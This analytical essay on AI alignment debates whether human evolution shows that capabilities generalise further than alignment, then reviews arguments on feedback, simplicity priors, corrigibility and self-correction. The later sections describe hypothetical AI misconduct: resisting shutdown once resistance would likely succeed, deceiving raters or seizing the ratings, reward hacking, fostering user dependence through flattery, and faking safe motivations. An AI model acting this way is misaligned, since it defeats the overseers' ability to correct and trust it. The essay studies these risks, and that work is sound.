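Sotala replies that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured using them. Gwern's comment already contains an answer to this. People can plan, and a man who reads the argument knows that donating would spread his genes. He can even predict that, over enough millennia, selection would produce men eager to use sperm banks. He still doesn't donate, so he lacks the desire rather than the information.

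In the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Jacob Cannell mentions exceptions, such as men who go to great lengths to father children by donation for little or no pay, and some who commit serious crimes to do it. His opponent, who writes as TekhneMakre, accepts most such cases but says they are very few. Another essay, *Some humans are fitness maximizers*, was withdrawn by its author after a discussion in which she accepted that she had not shown that any human maximizes fitness, even within human limits.

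### Counting the species instead

Cannell thinks all this examines the wrong thing. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he measures evolution's success with humans roughly by the number of copies of human genes, and estimates that humans exceed a typical great ape species by a factor of more than 10,000. He accuses Soares of criticizing one detail of a design while ignoring how well the design performs. He is not troubled that some individuals fail to reproduce, because in many species only a small fraction ever breed, and selection works by trying many variants and losing most of them.

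He also derives a prediction from the sharp left turn argument. If intelligence tended to break the link between what animals want and what spreads their genes, we should find traces of species that became clever, stopped reproducing and died out, such as ruined elephant cities or signs of intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly vanished. He knows of none. He acknowledges that our own survival is weak evidence, since we would not be here to discuss it otherwise, but we could still have found the ruins of other species.

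The absence of ruins is weak evidence, though, because we would also find none if human-level intelligence had evolved only once. In that case, we would still have just one example to learn from.

TekhneMakre's main objection is that selection favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, not genes that make the population larger. He imagines a gene that gives its carriers slightly more young than other members of the species, while each copy slightly reduces the number of young that everyone has. This gene spreads to the whole species, even if the species then dies out. A gene with the opposite effects would make the species larger, but selection would eliminate it. Sotala takes a similar case from a biology textbook. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water, so trunks spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they all spend energy on wood and bear less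 fruit than the bushes did.

One of Cannell's readers rejects share of the gene pool as a measure of success, because a gene that cut a population from a million to ten while reaching every survivor would get a perfect score. But selection has no foresight and can produce this result. Cannell argues that species also compete, so there is some selection against genes that harm the whole group. TekhneMakre accepts this but thinks that nearly all the selection that shaped humans took place within the species, which is the stronger position on the biology.

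Katja Grace, an AI researcher, defends a broader version of Cannell's view in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024). She writes that natural selection, in the widest sense, favours whatever tends to exist, including ideas, tools and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. Humanity may be about to do very well by this standard because it could plausibly spread to other stars, though it could also destroy itself. She finds it striking that crude urges suited to 200,000 BC might lead to such success. Gwern calls her argument group selection under another name, and repeats that selection favours individuals whose share of their group grows, even if they are driving that group to extinction.

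Another commenter makes an objection that matters more for AI. Surviving and spreading through the galaxy would help with almost any goal, so it is unsurprising that people want to. He would be far more optimistic about developers' chances if they wanted an AI to do only what nearly every goal would lead it to do anyway, but they want it to care about particular things that most goals do not require. TekhneMakre makes the same point about the past. People built up technology for their own reasons, and the power it gave them has, for now, led to more copies of human DNA. He looks instead at what people do once they have the means to choose.

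### The verdict on each yardstick

A little over eight billion people are alive. One reader of Cannell's post put the world's fertility in 2023 at 2.3 births per woman, without giving a source. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, and somewhat more where many children die young, so a world at 2.3 is not far from standing still. Byrnes adds that most countries are well below replacement. These figures suit whichever side chooses the measure:

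| Yardstick | Figure | How humans have done |
|---|---|---|
| People alive | Over 8 billion, more than 10,000 times a typical great ape species | Extremely well |
| Births per woman, whole world | About 2.3, against 2.1 for replacement | Roughly holding steady |
| Births per woman, most countries | Below 2.1 | Shrinking over time |
| People who have or want children | 78 percent in a 2022 study that Sotala cites | Fairly well |
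| A man's children, against the number he could have | A few, against hundreds | Very badly |

The first row records past reproduction, and the next two show where population size is heading. In a country where women have 1.4 children each, two-thirds of the replacement rate, each generation is about a third smaller than the last. After three generations, it is down to about 30 percent of its original size. The total population can stay near its peak for decades, so a large population today doesn't show that people's desires still lead them to reproduce.

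Some of Cannell's readers reply that selection will correct this. They expect groups with many children, such as the Amish, to become most of the world's population, and think people may come to love having children more than they love sex. Others doubt that genes can catch up, since cultures now change much faster. Even if selection does eventually correct human desires, AI developers can't count on an equivalent correction, because it would require some group with suitable desires to survive and many generations for that group to replace the others.

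The last row of the table, on sperm donation, is the most relevant to AI. It shows what humans choose when they have many more options than their ancestors did, and developers want to know what a system will choose when it has many more options than it had in training. Cannell's count of the human population is relevant if there are many AI systems, because then the aims of the whole population matter. He argues that a population can be well aligned even when nearly every member is not, and he expects many competing AIs. He concedes that his comparison would no longer hold if the first AI past some threshold took over the world, which would be like one medieval person seizing the world by magic. He puts the chance that humanity would still score well on genetic fitness in that medieval case at between 50 and 90 percent, and he recognises that this means a high risk of disaster.

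### Whether selection has a target at all

Sotala rejects an assumption both sides have made so far, that selection aims at fitness. He imagines breeding moths to be lighter. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a "light" gene variant, 48 carry one light and one dark, and 16 carry two dark. He lets all of the first group, three-quarters of the second, and half of the third breed. If each breeding moth passes on 100 gene copies, the light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark one from 80 to 2,600. Fitness is the number of new copies per original copy, so it is 5,400/120 = 45 for the light variant and 2,600/80 = 32.5 for the dark one.

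Sotala finds it strange to describe the moth breeder as optimizing for fitness, because the breeder wants pale moths and fitness only measures how strongly his choices favour each variant. In nature, the favoured trait changes over time. Factory soot made dark moths harder for birds to see, so selection favoured them until cleaner air favoured pale ones again. Some bacteria evolve a poison together with its antidote. Once every survivor is immune, they lose the poison and then the antidote, which leaves them vulnerable to the poison again.

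On this view, selection gave people separate desires, including desires for sex, children, children's safety and art, along with some way of weighing them against each other. It never gave them fitness as a goal. Sotala thinks that people still have these desires. Birth control, in a broad sense that includes infanticide, is not new either. He cites fieldwork among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom a small child is a burden, have generally had smaller families than farmers, for whom children are workers. He borrows Hanson's suggestion that modern people are returning to forager habits because they are richer. If so, people still weigh their desires as they always did, and an AI that developers train for one constant goal should hold on to it better than we hold on to our mixture of desires.

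Gwern answers that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception because the mother has already borne the burden and danger of pregnancy, which is why birth rates change so much when contraception arrives. Another commenter disputes that selection's target shifts. A program that learns Go by playing other programs is rewarded for different tactics as its opponents adapt, but it is always rewarded for winning. Moths likewise became darker or paler according to what helped them survive and reproduce. Sotala replies that Go always rewards the same thing, whereas selection sometimes favours opposite traits at different times.

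Their exchange ends closer to agreement than it began. Sotala accepts that a desire keeps operating even when it no longer has the effect that selection favoured it for, and that an AI's trained behaviour could go astray in new circumstances in the same way. He rejects only the stronger inference that we should expect that behaviour to change beyond recognition. His critic thinks the sharp left turn argument requires only the part Sotala accepts, because general desires such as curiosity and altruism can lead to entirely new actions. For nearly all of history nobody could eradicate a disease, and then people with the same desires as their ancestors eradicated smallpox.

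Sotala finds this example reassuring. Ancient people would have understood why we wanted to end a disease, so he doubts that the turn was sharp. But our ancestors had the same desires as we do, while AI developers are in a position more like natural selection's. They are outside the AI's mind and judge what it does by their own standard. Human motives can be familiar to other humans and still depart from the standard that shaped them.

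Soares also considers the objection that natural selection cannot want anything. He agrees, but says this is hardly reassuring, because an AI might look at our muddled wishes and conclude that we are not coherent enough to have clear goals either.

### Two training runs

Pope agrees that people are misaligned with fitness, and calls the misalignment nearly total. He objects to the usual account of how it arose, in which Africa was the training environment, the modern world is the deployment environment, and the system misbehaved once deployed.

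Each person's brain starts learning afresh, so nobody alive today learned anything in ancient Africa. The brain keeps learning throughout life from reward signals, such as pleasure and pain, and from errors in its own predictions. A prehistoric hunter and a modern accountant are therefore the products of two training runs of much the same learning system on different data. Similarly, suppose a developer trains one copy of a program on photographs of birds and a fresh copy on X-rays. The second copy won't have learned anything about birds, but the developer can't infer from this how the first copy would handle unusual photographs.

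Pope also points out that none of the brain's reward signals measures genetic fitness. Natural selection could influence what a person learned to want only through the genes that set up these signals, so he thinks it was easy to predict that people would not come to want fitness. AI developers can instead put their target into the training signal, for example by scoring answers for honesty. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, a character called Simplicia makes a similar case. She says experience flatly contradicts the idea that training for a result cannot produce it, since developers train systems for very specific tasks all the time.

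This advantage is real but smaller than it sounds. Developers can only score whether an answer seems honest to a rater or passes a test for honesty, much as the brain rewards sweetness rather than nourishment. The program that looked for chest drains did so even though its training signal was defined in terms of collapsed lungs. But developers can change the signal within days when they see it going wrong, which natural selection could not do within anyone's lifetime.

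Mowshowitz accepts the point about fresh training runs but questions whether it should comfort anyone. If modern people differ from ancient people because they learned from different data, then what a mind comes to want depends heavily on its learning process, data and conditions, and developers will keep changing all three as they build more capable systems. He also thinks it highly unlikely that any AI's exact training target will be human values, even if someone knew how to specify them.

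On his account, the human case shows that similar learners can end up with very different aims when their circumstances differ, rather than that a finished system's aims can fail in a new setting. That problem is more manageable because developers can test each new model before they release it, but it gives them less reason to assume that a method that worked on the last model will work on the next.

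Pope's objection is strongest for systems whose learning stops before anyone uses them. Many of the people who took up modern contraception when it arrived were adults who had grown up without it, so their behaviour changed within a single lifetime. Pope can say that their brains were still in training, but then so is an AI that keeps learning after its release, and it will meet situations that its developers never prepared it for.

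Mowshowitz adds that natural selection acts as a slow form of supervision on people to some extent. Cultures that discourage having children, such as monastic ones, limit their own size. Now that cultures change faster than generations pass, this check works less well, and many more people live in cultures with low birth rates. If an AI learned faster than people could check it, it might escape supervision in the same way.

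### The story of Ev

Byrnes thinks the evolution analogy is perfectly good for showing that something is possible, but he wants a closer match to AI training for anything more detailed. He compares the genome to the code that developers write, and one brain's lifetime of learning to training. Evolution corresponds at most to an automatic search for good values of a few settings in that code. Since people write the rest of the code deliberately, he replaces evolution with a programmer.

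The programmer is Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago. She wants each of them to have about as many descendants as possible, given what everyone else is doing. She can't raise everyone's fitness, because fitness is relative and its average across the species is fixed. She gives them brains that can learn about the world and innate drives that steer the learning. She makes injuries hurt and sugar taste good to hungry people. She tries out groups of humans in Africa, adjusts the design until they do well, and leaves them alone until 2025.

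When Ev returns, she finds much that she could not have predicted in detail. Some people care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky or which tattoos they have. Others dislike parts of her design and alter them, taking Ozempic for hunger, Adderall for attention and hormones for fertility. She made sweetness pleasant with fruit and honey in mind, and people have invented ice cream. She gave them a taste for exploring so that they would get to know their surroundings, and they explore imaginary worlds in video games.

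Byrnes sees a pattern in the last group, where people have found more direct ways to trigger their drives over time. When an AI system does this with its training signal, researchers call it reward hacking. He stresses that individuals often do not want to trigger their drives this way. For example, most people who know cocaine would feel good have no wish to take it. But cultures seem to move in that direction as their technology improves. He thinks our deepest values, which come from our social drives, have held up fairly well so far because technology could not easily satisfy those drives. He worries about what AI companions will do to those values.

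Ev's humans behaved well in Africa even though none of them wanted fitness or had heard of it. Lacking that goal did little harm there, because good food, sex and caring for children led to descendants anyway. It mattered more as people gained more power to change their surroundings.

Byrnes refuses to say whether Ev is pleased, because she is fictional and readers can give her any purpose that would have led to the same design. If people one day replace their DNA with some other molecule, she might be delighted that they still have descendants or appalled that the DNA is gone. The long argument over whether humans are a success for evolution has the same problem, since evolutionary history doesn't determine how to apply the standard to cases that never came up before. Byrnes needs only Ev's surprise, because programmers who build AI might also be surprised, and unpleasantly.

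### Which lessons survive

Replacing evolution with Ev removes several features of the human case that critics object to. Ev writes the drives herself and tests the result. She does not search blindly, spend billions of times more effort on brains than on her own designs, or work without any idea of what a brain is. But a careful designer can know every drive she installed and still fail to predict what her creatures will want once they have transformed their world. The good behaviour of Ev's creatures in her tests did not show that they shared her goal.

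Byrnes also accepts a limited version of the sharp turn. He supposes that Ev designed wasps and trees as well, and checked on each after 5,000 generations. They sometimes surprised her, usually because the climate or a competitor had changed. Humans surprised her far more because they had changed their own circumstances, through the open-ended learning that Byrnes thinks AI will also acquire. He expects that she would be even more shocked if she came back in another 100,000 years.

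Pope's objection still partly applies to the story. Ev's humans are also a long series of fresh brains that learn from new data, and Byrnes compares their whole civilisation with one AI or group of AIs at work. The comparison fits best if the AIs keep learning and pass what they learn to one another. The story still depends on human history, but only on what people did with their drives, not on how selection produced them, so it doesn't rely on any inference from natural selection to AI training.

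### The tools that Ev lacked

An obvious complaint is that Ev should have guessed that creatures who loved sugar would invent sweets. Byrnes hopes that developers will do better, but he points out that such guesses look easy only in hindsight. He also expects at least some developers to be careless. He has argued repeatedly that drives the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposes to build into AI would lead to callous pursuit of power, and LeCun has kept proposing them.

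The better objection is that developers have tools that played no part in evolution. They can run an AI in a sealed test environment, inspect some of its internal workings, train it to accept correction, and watch it while it operates. Byrnes divides these into tools used before release and tools for supervising a running system.

He supports testing before release but doubts that it can give anyone much confidence about a system that keeps learning. He has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can examine his own mind, yet he is still radically uncertain what humanity will be like in the distant future. An AI that ran a company would have to keep working out new things in new fields, and its developers could not test its reactions to ideas it had not yet had. He compares this to how a person's goals may change over decades, rather than in the time it takes to answer a question.

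He takes supervision more seriously, because Ev left people unsupervised for 100,000 years, whereas developers could follow every step and give feedback on each new option as it appeared. People use AI models this way now, and Byrnes is happy with it. He doubts that it can last, because he thinks people are involved today largely to supply judgment that the models lack. Once a system can judge and build on its own ideas, having a person approve each step will slow it down, and its owners will have reason to remove that person.

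Developers could also try to make the intended goal explicit by training an AI that has learned the concept of human flourishing to pursue it. Ev had no way to make genetic fitness an explicit goal in anyone's mind. Byrnes says only that such plans are not completely certain to cause human extinction. The goal would have to stay sound as the AI's ideas and options changed repeatedly, with no later chance to correct it. We can't learn from human history whether it would, because Ev never gave anyone a learned concept as a permanent goal.

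## Which reasons for the claim do not rest on evolution?

If human history can't settle what an AI will aim at, the reasons for the claim have to come from how AI training works and from what any capable planner has reason to do. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar said that Soares and Yudkowsky had not given very detailed arguments for their claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment. He collected the arguments he could find or think of, nine for the claim and seven against. Only one of the nine appeals to human evolution.

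### Many kinds of training, one set of skills

Soares's main reason is that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well". An attractor is a state that a process reaches from many starting points, as a ball released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. Soares thinks an AI would learn the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully from very different kinds of training, because one simple logical structure underlies those lessons. He compares this with arithmetic, where a few rules cover cases such as four people pooling their bags of apples and dividing them between two. Someone who practiced with coins would learn the same rules.

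Soares sees nothing that pulls a system's goal towards the developers' choice as strongly as training pulls the system towards general skill. He infers that enough training of almost any kind will produce a capable system, but that its goal will depend on accidents of the training. He adds that a system can do impressive things without getting far towards general skill. Humans beat chimpanzees at an enormous range of skills without being especially rational by any absolute standard.

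Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, gives a more practical version in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, which he wrote at the company Goodfire AI and published on 19 August 2026. He observes that a training environment is never quite what its designers think it is, because it contains wrong labels, bugs and strategies that nobody considered. If developers mean to train a model on weather data but give it Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, it will be worse at weather than they hoped, but it will still know more and be smarter than before. Even a model that learns to deceive its supervisor gets practice at being clever. But a mistake in training a goal teaches the model a different goal from the one intended.

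Bushnaq goes further than Soares. He imagines a model whose goal is shaped around humanlike empathy. While working through ten million calculus problems, it would spend some effort wondering whether this was the best way to do good, or whether its overseers approved of it. A model with a stranger goal that suited calculus drills better would score slightly higher, so training would favour it. Raters may likewise reward agreeableness more than sincerity. If this is right, the scoring pushes the model's goal away from what the developers want even before any distribution shift.

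The strength of that push depends on how much score the AI loses by having the better aim, because gradient descent cannot act on a distraction that never changes an answer. Bushnaq expects the problem to grow as developers rely more on long, open-ended reinforcement learning. Such training gives the AI more freedom to do things its designers did not foresee and makes it harder for them to guess which aims will score best.

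The best reply is that a language model's goal is already constrained when this kind of training begins, because the model has learned from human writing to imitate many kinds of people and characters. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* explains the persona selection model, on which training a model to say X in response to Y teaches it to be the kind of character in its training text that would say X in response to Y. According to *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, concepts such as "helpful" and "harmless" are real features of this range of characters, and developers can select for them without much difficulty. Training data can also shift the range of characters. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), extra training documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment scores of fairly small models from 45 to 9 percent, and the effect shrank but survived later training.

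So developers can at least partly set the parameter through the text they choose. Soares could answer that the later, more demanding training will reset it. Even the writer who describes how well persona selection has worked thinks it is a risky plan for systems far more capable than people. Researchers can study directly in neural networks how much of the original character survives the later training.

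Kumar objects, more basically, that there may be no such parameter. Ideal planning takes more computation than any real computer can do, and the shortcuts that real systems use may not divide neatly into a goal and the skills that serve it. He notes that people seem to care about many different things and mostly don't try to remake the world for one simple objective. Developers can also build valuable narrow tools, such as a chip designer, that have no aims about the wider world. If capable AI turns out like this, Soares's picture of a system with one adjustable goal is wrong. But an AI with a loose collection of aims could still have the wrong ones, and companies are already building agents that pursue assigned objectives through hours of work.

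The part of the argument about goals does not rely on human evolution. Planning skill would serve almost any goal, and one can see this without knowing how humans came to exist. The part about skills is harder to separate from evolution, because humans are Soares's example of what happens when something slides into the capabilities well.

### Feedback on beliefs and feedback on goals

In item 21, Yudkowsky argues that gradient descent corrects false beliefs but not an unintended goal that fits the training cases. Kumar's list includes the reply that developers also train models on records of which answers people prefer, so an answer people dislike raises the loss just as a wrong prediction does. The pressure toward preferred answers might be as strong as the pressure toward accurate predictions. Developers already put great effort into examples of safe behaviour, and better AI could help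 them produce many more, with greater variety.

One of Kumar's readers objected that the model learns from a loss that does not capture what people want. An AI could earn excellent ratings by deceiving the raters or by taking control of the ratings. In the copy of his list that MIRI publishes, Yudkowsky writes that ratings do not reliably measure whether an action was good, because some actions fool the rater. He also writes that human raters make regular, predictable mistakes, so a model that learns to predict their ratings perfectly learns their mistakes too. Collecting more ratings does not remove these mistakes, just as more readings from a thermometer that always runs two degrees high do not reveal the true temperature.

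The researcher John Wentworth developed the point in a comment on the list. Suppose developers start with a crude signal such as human approval and plan to repair it each time it fails. They need some way to notice the failures. Wentworth says that whatever they use is the real feedback signal, because it guides the whole cycle of design and repair, and that it is crude too. People often cannot tell where a problem arose, even in hindsight. The same cycle works well for capabilities, since almost any feedback on a reasonably complex task rewards skill. He concludes that aligning a very strong system will take something more than feedback, though he does not claim to have proved alignment impossible.

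Another commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that feedback does not have to be a perfect target because its purpose is to change how the AI thinks. The commenter imagines an AI that says it hates dogs and then denies having said so. When the trainer penalises the lie, the training weakens whatever patterns of thought produced it. The AI may learn to be honest where a person would lie, or it may learn something quite alien. On this view, corrections matter because of the kinds of thinking they build up, and those could be good even if a system that maximised the ratings at all costs would be dangerous.

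After talking in person, the two found more common ground. The critic agreed that developers cannot align an AI just by watching whether it behaves well and adjusting the training, unless they have some theory for interpreting what they see. This is weaker than what Wentworth seemed to claim in the original comment, since feedback could still work if developers understand what it does to a network.

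Others hoped that AI could help with the judging. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and in recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate the work of other AIs. Kumar adds that overseers have some advantages, because they can look inside the AI and test it on invented situations. Wentworth replied that developers can use only human feedback to judge whether an assistant is really helping. He also thinks the plan works only if protecting people from deception is easier than deceiving them in nearly every case, since a hostile system would look for the exceptions. In practice, deceivers often beat the people who try to expose them.

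A defender of the plan answered that people's judgments are unreliable mainly in borderline cases. Almost everyone is sure that they don't want to be killed. This suits the modest standard that Yudkowsky and Soares set, since an AI can make many mistakes about human preferences without killing a billion people. But the answer only helps when the people judging a proposal understand what it would do. A rater can reject a proposal to poison a city, but may approve a chemical process whose effects nobody on the team can work out. *Giving AIs safe motivations* says the most central challenge is that developers can't safely and directly test whether they have given an advanced AI the right motivations.

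The feedback argument also does not divide capabilities from alignment as cleanly as item 21 suggests. Some alignment failures are easy to check, such as deleting a file after an instruction to leave it alone, while some skills are hard to check, including research judgment, in which OpenAI's agents remain weak. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI models barely seem to try on very hard-to-check tasks, especially conceptual work and writing. It suggests that this is related to the models' habit of seeking apparent success, though it probably has partly separate causes. If what matters is whether developers can check the result, weak feedback will hold back some of the capabilities that would make an AI dangerous, as well as its alignment.

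An imbalance remains, because much of what makes a system aligned cannot be checked. Kumar gives an economic reason to expect this imbalance to last. Data about the world are cheaper and more plentiful than data about what people want, and at lower levels of capability it is more profitable to make a system more capable than to make it more aligned. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that a model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints, and that a change meant to make it safer can affect the others in unexpected ways.

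Removing Yudkowsky's sentence about hominids and the Moon from item 21 would not weaken the argument. Its premises concern loss, ratings and the limits of human judgment, all of which researchers can examine in existing AI systems.

### Simple worlds and complicated wishes

Feedback alone cannot explain why a model's beliefs should hold up in new situations, because training has not tested them there. It has not tested the model's goal there either, so something else must make the beliefs, but not the goal, generalise correctly.

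Yudkowsky's item 22 gives a possible reason. He thinks that a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated thinking machines work, and that alignment has no comparable core. Kumar puts this in terms of description length, the number of bits needed to write something down exactly. The general methods of intelligence might have a short description, while "do what this person means" or "accept correction" might need a much longer one. He also suggests that the laws that govern the world may be simpler than the principles behind what people value. If training tends to find simple solutions first, it will find general intelligence before the intended goal.

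Researchers often model this tendency with a simplicity prior, which weights a solution that takes K bits to describe in proportion to 2⁻ᴷ. If the intended goal takes ten more bits to describe than a rival goal that fits the training data equally well, the rival starts with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight. Gradient descent does not follow this formula exactly, but many researchers think neural networks are biased towards simple solutions.

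Further data can overcome such a lead. If developers add cases in which the two goals recommend different answers, and raters choose the intended answer nine times in ten, each correctly rated case multiplies the odds in favour of the intended goal by 9. Four such cases multiply the odds by 6,561, which is more than enough. If the raters instead tend to prefer the rival's answer in these cases, as when they reward flattery, more cases increase the rival's lead. Besides its premise about length, the argument therefore needs the premise that the cases that distinguish the two goals are missing or wrongly rated.

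The length of a goal's description also depends on what the learner already knows. A language model trained on a great deal of human writing may need only a short description to point it at a concept it already has, and some critics argue from this that alignment could generalize further than capabilities. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, where eight of the team's researchers comment on Yudkowsky's list, one mostly agreed with item 22 but thought that something like "help this agent" was a fairly simple core.

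Another way to resist the argument is to require less of an AI's motivations. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that they don't have to match human values or even use human concepts. They only have to make the AI behave safely when it actually gets a chance to act against people. Many different sets of motivations would do this, and some may have short descriptions. The essay acknowledges that some worries remain. An AI with a long-term goal and rules against killing or lying might look for a harmful plan that its rules narrowly fail to forbid, and an AI might also pretend to have safe motivations during training.

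An approximately correct concept might also fail when a system searches many plans for the best one. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution* welcomes signs that language models understand human values in a nuanced way, but doubts that their concepts match ours precisely enough to withstand such a search. Suppose an AI and its developers agree about 99.9 percent of possible plans. If the AI searches a million plans, they will disagree about roughly a thousand, and the AI may well choose one of those, because it is more likely to choose a plan that it overrates.

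The argument about capabilities does draw on the human case. Yudkowsky says that the simplicity of the core is why humans can walk on the Moon, and people are the main reason to believe that a fairly compact design can yield such wide ability. But people reached the Moon with the help of accumulated culture, so it is unclear how much of that ability a simple core provides. For alignment, item 22 compares the search for a simple core with natural selection's failure to make people want reproductive fitness. Without that comparison, a reader could still use what is known about language models to judge how simple the intended goal is.

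### Correction as an obstacle

The claim that the transition breaks earlier safety training rests mainly on Soares's point that shutdown interferes with almost any goal. Yudkowsky makes the same point in item 23 with the example of a robot that can't bring you coffee if it has been shut down. Kumar extends it to every attempt to redirect a planner, because a plan that works in a difficult field must anticipate or adapt to obstacles, and redirection is one of them.

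Suppose that an AI values finishing its task at 100 points and anything else at nothing. If it accepts the developers' control, there is a 10 percent chance that they will switch it off before it finishes, so it can expect 90 points. If it resists and fails, they will certainly switch it off, so resisting is the better choice only when its chance of success exceeds 90 percent. A weak AI will cooperate only because its chance is lower than that. As it becomes more capable, its chance rises, and past 90 percent it starts to resist, although its goal has not changed and it would have obeyed in every test done when it was weaker.

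It is hard to fix this by making the AI value being switched off as well. If finishing the task is worth 100 points and shutdown is worth 60, the AI still prefers to finish. If shutdown is worth 120, it will try to get itself switched off. It is indifferent only if shutdown is worth exactly 100, and even then it has no reason to keep the switch working. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to bring the shutdown about.

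He also expects training to be a poor substitute for a formula. He compares it to training a system on arithmetic until it has learned the general rules, then teaching it that 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case. The system may repeat this answer in the training problems, but the exception is likely to break on unfamiliar ones because it conflicts with everything else the system has learned. Teaching an AI to like a particular colour would be easier, since good planning has no bearing on that preference.

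This argument applies only to a system that chooses actions for their expected results and cares enough about those results for correction to get in the way. Critics mostly attack that condition. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, item 23 is among the claims that drew the most agreement, but two team members objected to the conclusions Yudkowsky draws from it. One thought that developers could avoid building systems that reason about consequences without limit. Another accepted that such reasoning conflicts with correction, but denied that every capable mind tends towards a pure form of it. People accept many limits on what they will do for their goals, and a mind could treat "do not deceive the people in charge" as a similar limit.

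Developers are trying something like this. Anthropic has written a constitution for its model Claude that describes the character it wants the model to have. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* notes that the document tells Claude to avoid actions that would influence its own training, but still argues that it gives Claude too much licence to resist correction. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* traces the concern that an AI might resist correction to a 2015 entry in a wiki on AI alignment, written before any language model was capable of doing so.

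The arithmetic comparison would fail if accepting correction were part of a system's character from early in training, because it would then be one of the things the system cared about and not an exception to them. But nobody can check this on the weaker system, because by the 90 percent calculation both kinds of AI would behave alike until one of them had a good chance of success.

This reasoning does not rely on any fact about human evolution. It requires only an agent with a goal and enough understanding to see that a shutdown would interfere with that goal. It implies that a bad goal would be harder to repair, but other arguments are needed to show that the goal is likely to be bad. If an AI aimed at exactly what its makers intended, its reluctance to accept a mistaken correction would be much less alarming.

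### Mistakes that a system can find for itself

A developer may check a model thoroughly in training and still leave small flaws in it. Bushnaq's other main argument is about what happens to those flaws later, when the model is working on its own and training may have ended.

He imagines a model that has learned to calculate logarithms but, through some accident in its training data, strongly expects the answers to start with the digit 2. When it has to find the power to which 2 must be raised to give 1,000, it writes 2.97 instead of about 9.97. Any check would expose the mistake, since 2 to the power 2.97 is only about 8. If the model does not check, the error may surface later, when its code fails to run or its simulation of a suspension bridge in a storm gives absurd results. Because the model is trying to make the simulation work, it traces the fault to the logarithm and tries again,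 ignoring its expectation, without a trainer having to intervene.

The second flaw is in the model's desires. Its developers meant to teach it to be kind, but the raters also gave high marks to flattery. It learned to value doing things that seem kind and, when it can, making people psychologically dependent on it. One day it notices this desire in itself. Nothing in the world contradicts the desire the way the bridge contradicted the logarithm, because dependent users are exactly what it wanted. Whether it changes anything will depend on what else it values at the time.

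Bushnaq infers that slightly broken capabilities tend to repair themselves while slightly broken alignment does not. Any agent that pursues goals in the world keeps getting evidence about how well its beliefs and methods work, even after its developers stop supervising it. But departing from its developers' intentions causes no problem that the agent would recognise. This argument is stronger than item 21 in one respect, because it would apply even if preference data corrected goals during training just as well as prediction errors corrected beliefs.

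Such a model might have a reason to remove the desire if it mostly cared about its users. It might recognise that dependence harms them and remove the desire for their sake. People sometimes work to overcome cravings for a similar reason. Bushnaq allows for this, but points out that the model might instead decide that it disliked being kind, or blend kindness and flattery into a new trait. Its other values could correct a flaw only if they conflicted with it, so the outcome depends on how much of the original training took hold.

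A more ambitious reply, suggested in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, is that good principles of learning correct themselves, so developers could aim an AI at an abstract idea of what human values would be if people thought about them further. The AI would then treat its current picture of human values as a best guess. If it wrongly thought that people like being dependent, that would be a mistake about the world, and the AI would have the same kind of reason to fix it as it had to fix the logarithm. Interviews with unhappy users would be evidence against this belief, as the collapsing bridge was against the logarithm.

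This reply turns an error in the AI's values into an error in its beliefs, but it cannot do so for an error in the aim itself. If developers accidentally gave the AI an aim slightly different from what people would want on reflection, the AI would get better at working out what that aim required. Bushnaq accepts that an AI could come to want whatever its developers wanted it to want, but says they would first have to instil that desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the AI's decisions. The disagreement is over whether they can get this one aim right, which is a much smaller task than getting every value right.

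Bushnaq also uses human evolution to illustrate the contrast. Adrenaline helped our ancestors escape tigers but now makes some people do badly in mathematics tests, and they try to stay calm because they want to pass. Sexual desire no longer leads as reliably to children, but people feel little need to correct that. The evolutionary example makes the idea easy to grasp, but the logarithm and flattery examples support the argument without it.

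### If progress is smooth

Kumar's last objection is that AI companies will work hard on every profitable field, including bioengineering, psychology and AI research itself, so they will use up any overhang and progress will look smooth. Developers could then test their alignment methods on slightly weaker systems before relying on them for slightly stronger ones, and gradually replace shallow methods with deeper ones.

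Gradual progress would not remove these reasons for expecting a gap. A planner's incentive to avoid shutdown does not depend on how fast it became a good planner, and a system's desire for users to depend on it is no easier to detect from inside when it develops slowly. Gradual progress does give developers more chances to find such flaws from outside. That would help a great deal with flaws that appear in weaker systems, but much less with behaviour that changes only when resistance becomes likely to succeed.

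Kumar also suggests how a jump could make things worse. An advance in general reasoning might improve a system's performance in several fields at once, and it would probably also improve the system's ability to understand and deceive its trainers. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, one team member agreed that capability gains in different fields are correlated but added that fast gains need not be discontinuous. Another pointed out that researchers can look for examples of later problems in today's less intelligent systems, as they have done in small experiments where AI systems learn the wrong goal.

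### How independent are these reasons?

Several arguments for the same conclusion support it more than any one of them alone, but only to the extent that they could fail separately. The attractor, feedback, description-length and self-correction arguments all assume that ordinary training can produce a general skill that applies far beyond the training tasks, so anyone who doubts this has a reason to doubt all four.

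Some invented numbers illustrate how much this matters. If each of the four reasons has a 50 percent chance of being sound and they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent. If all four also need the shared assumption, and it has a 60 percent chance of being true, the chance that at least one is sound falls to 0.6 × 94, or about 56 percent.

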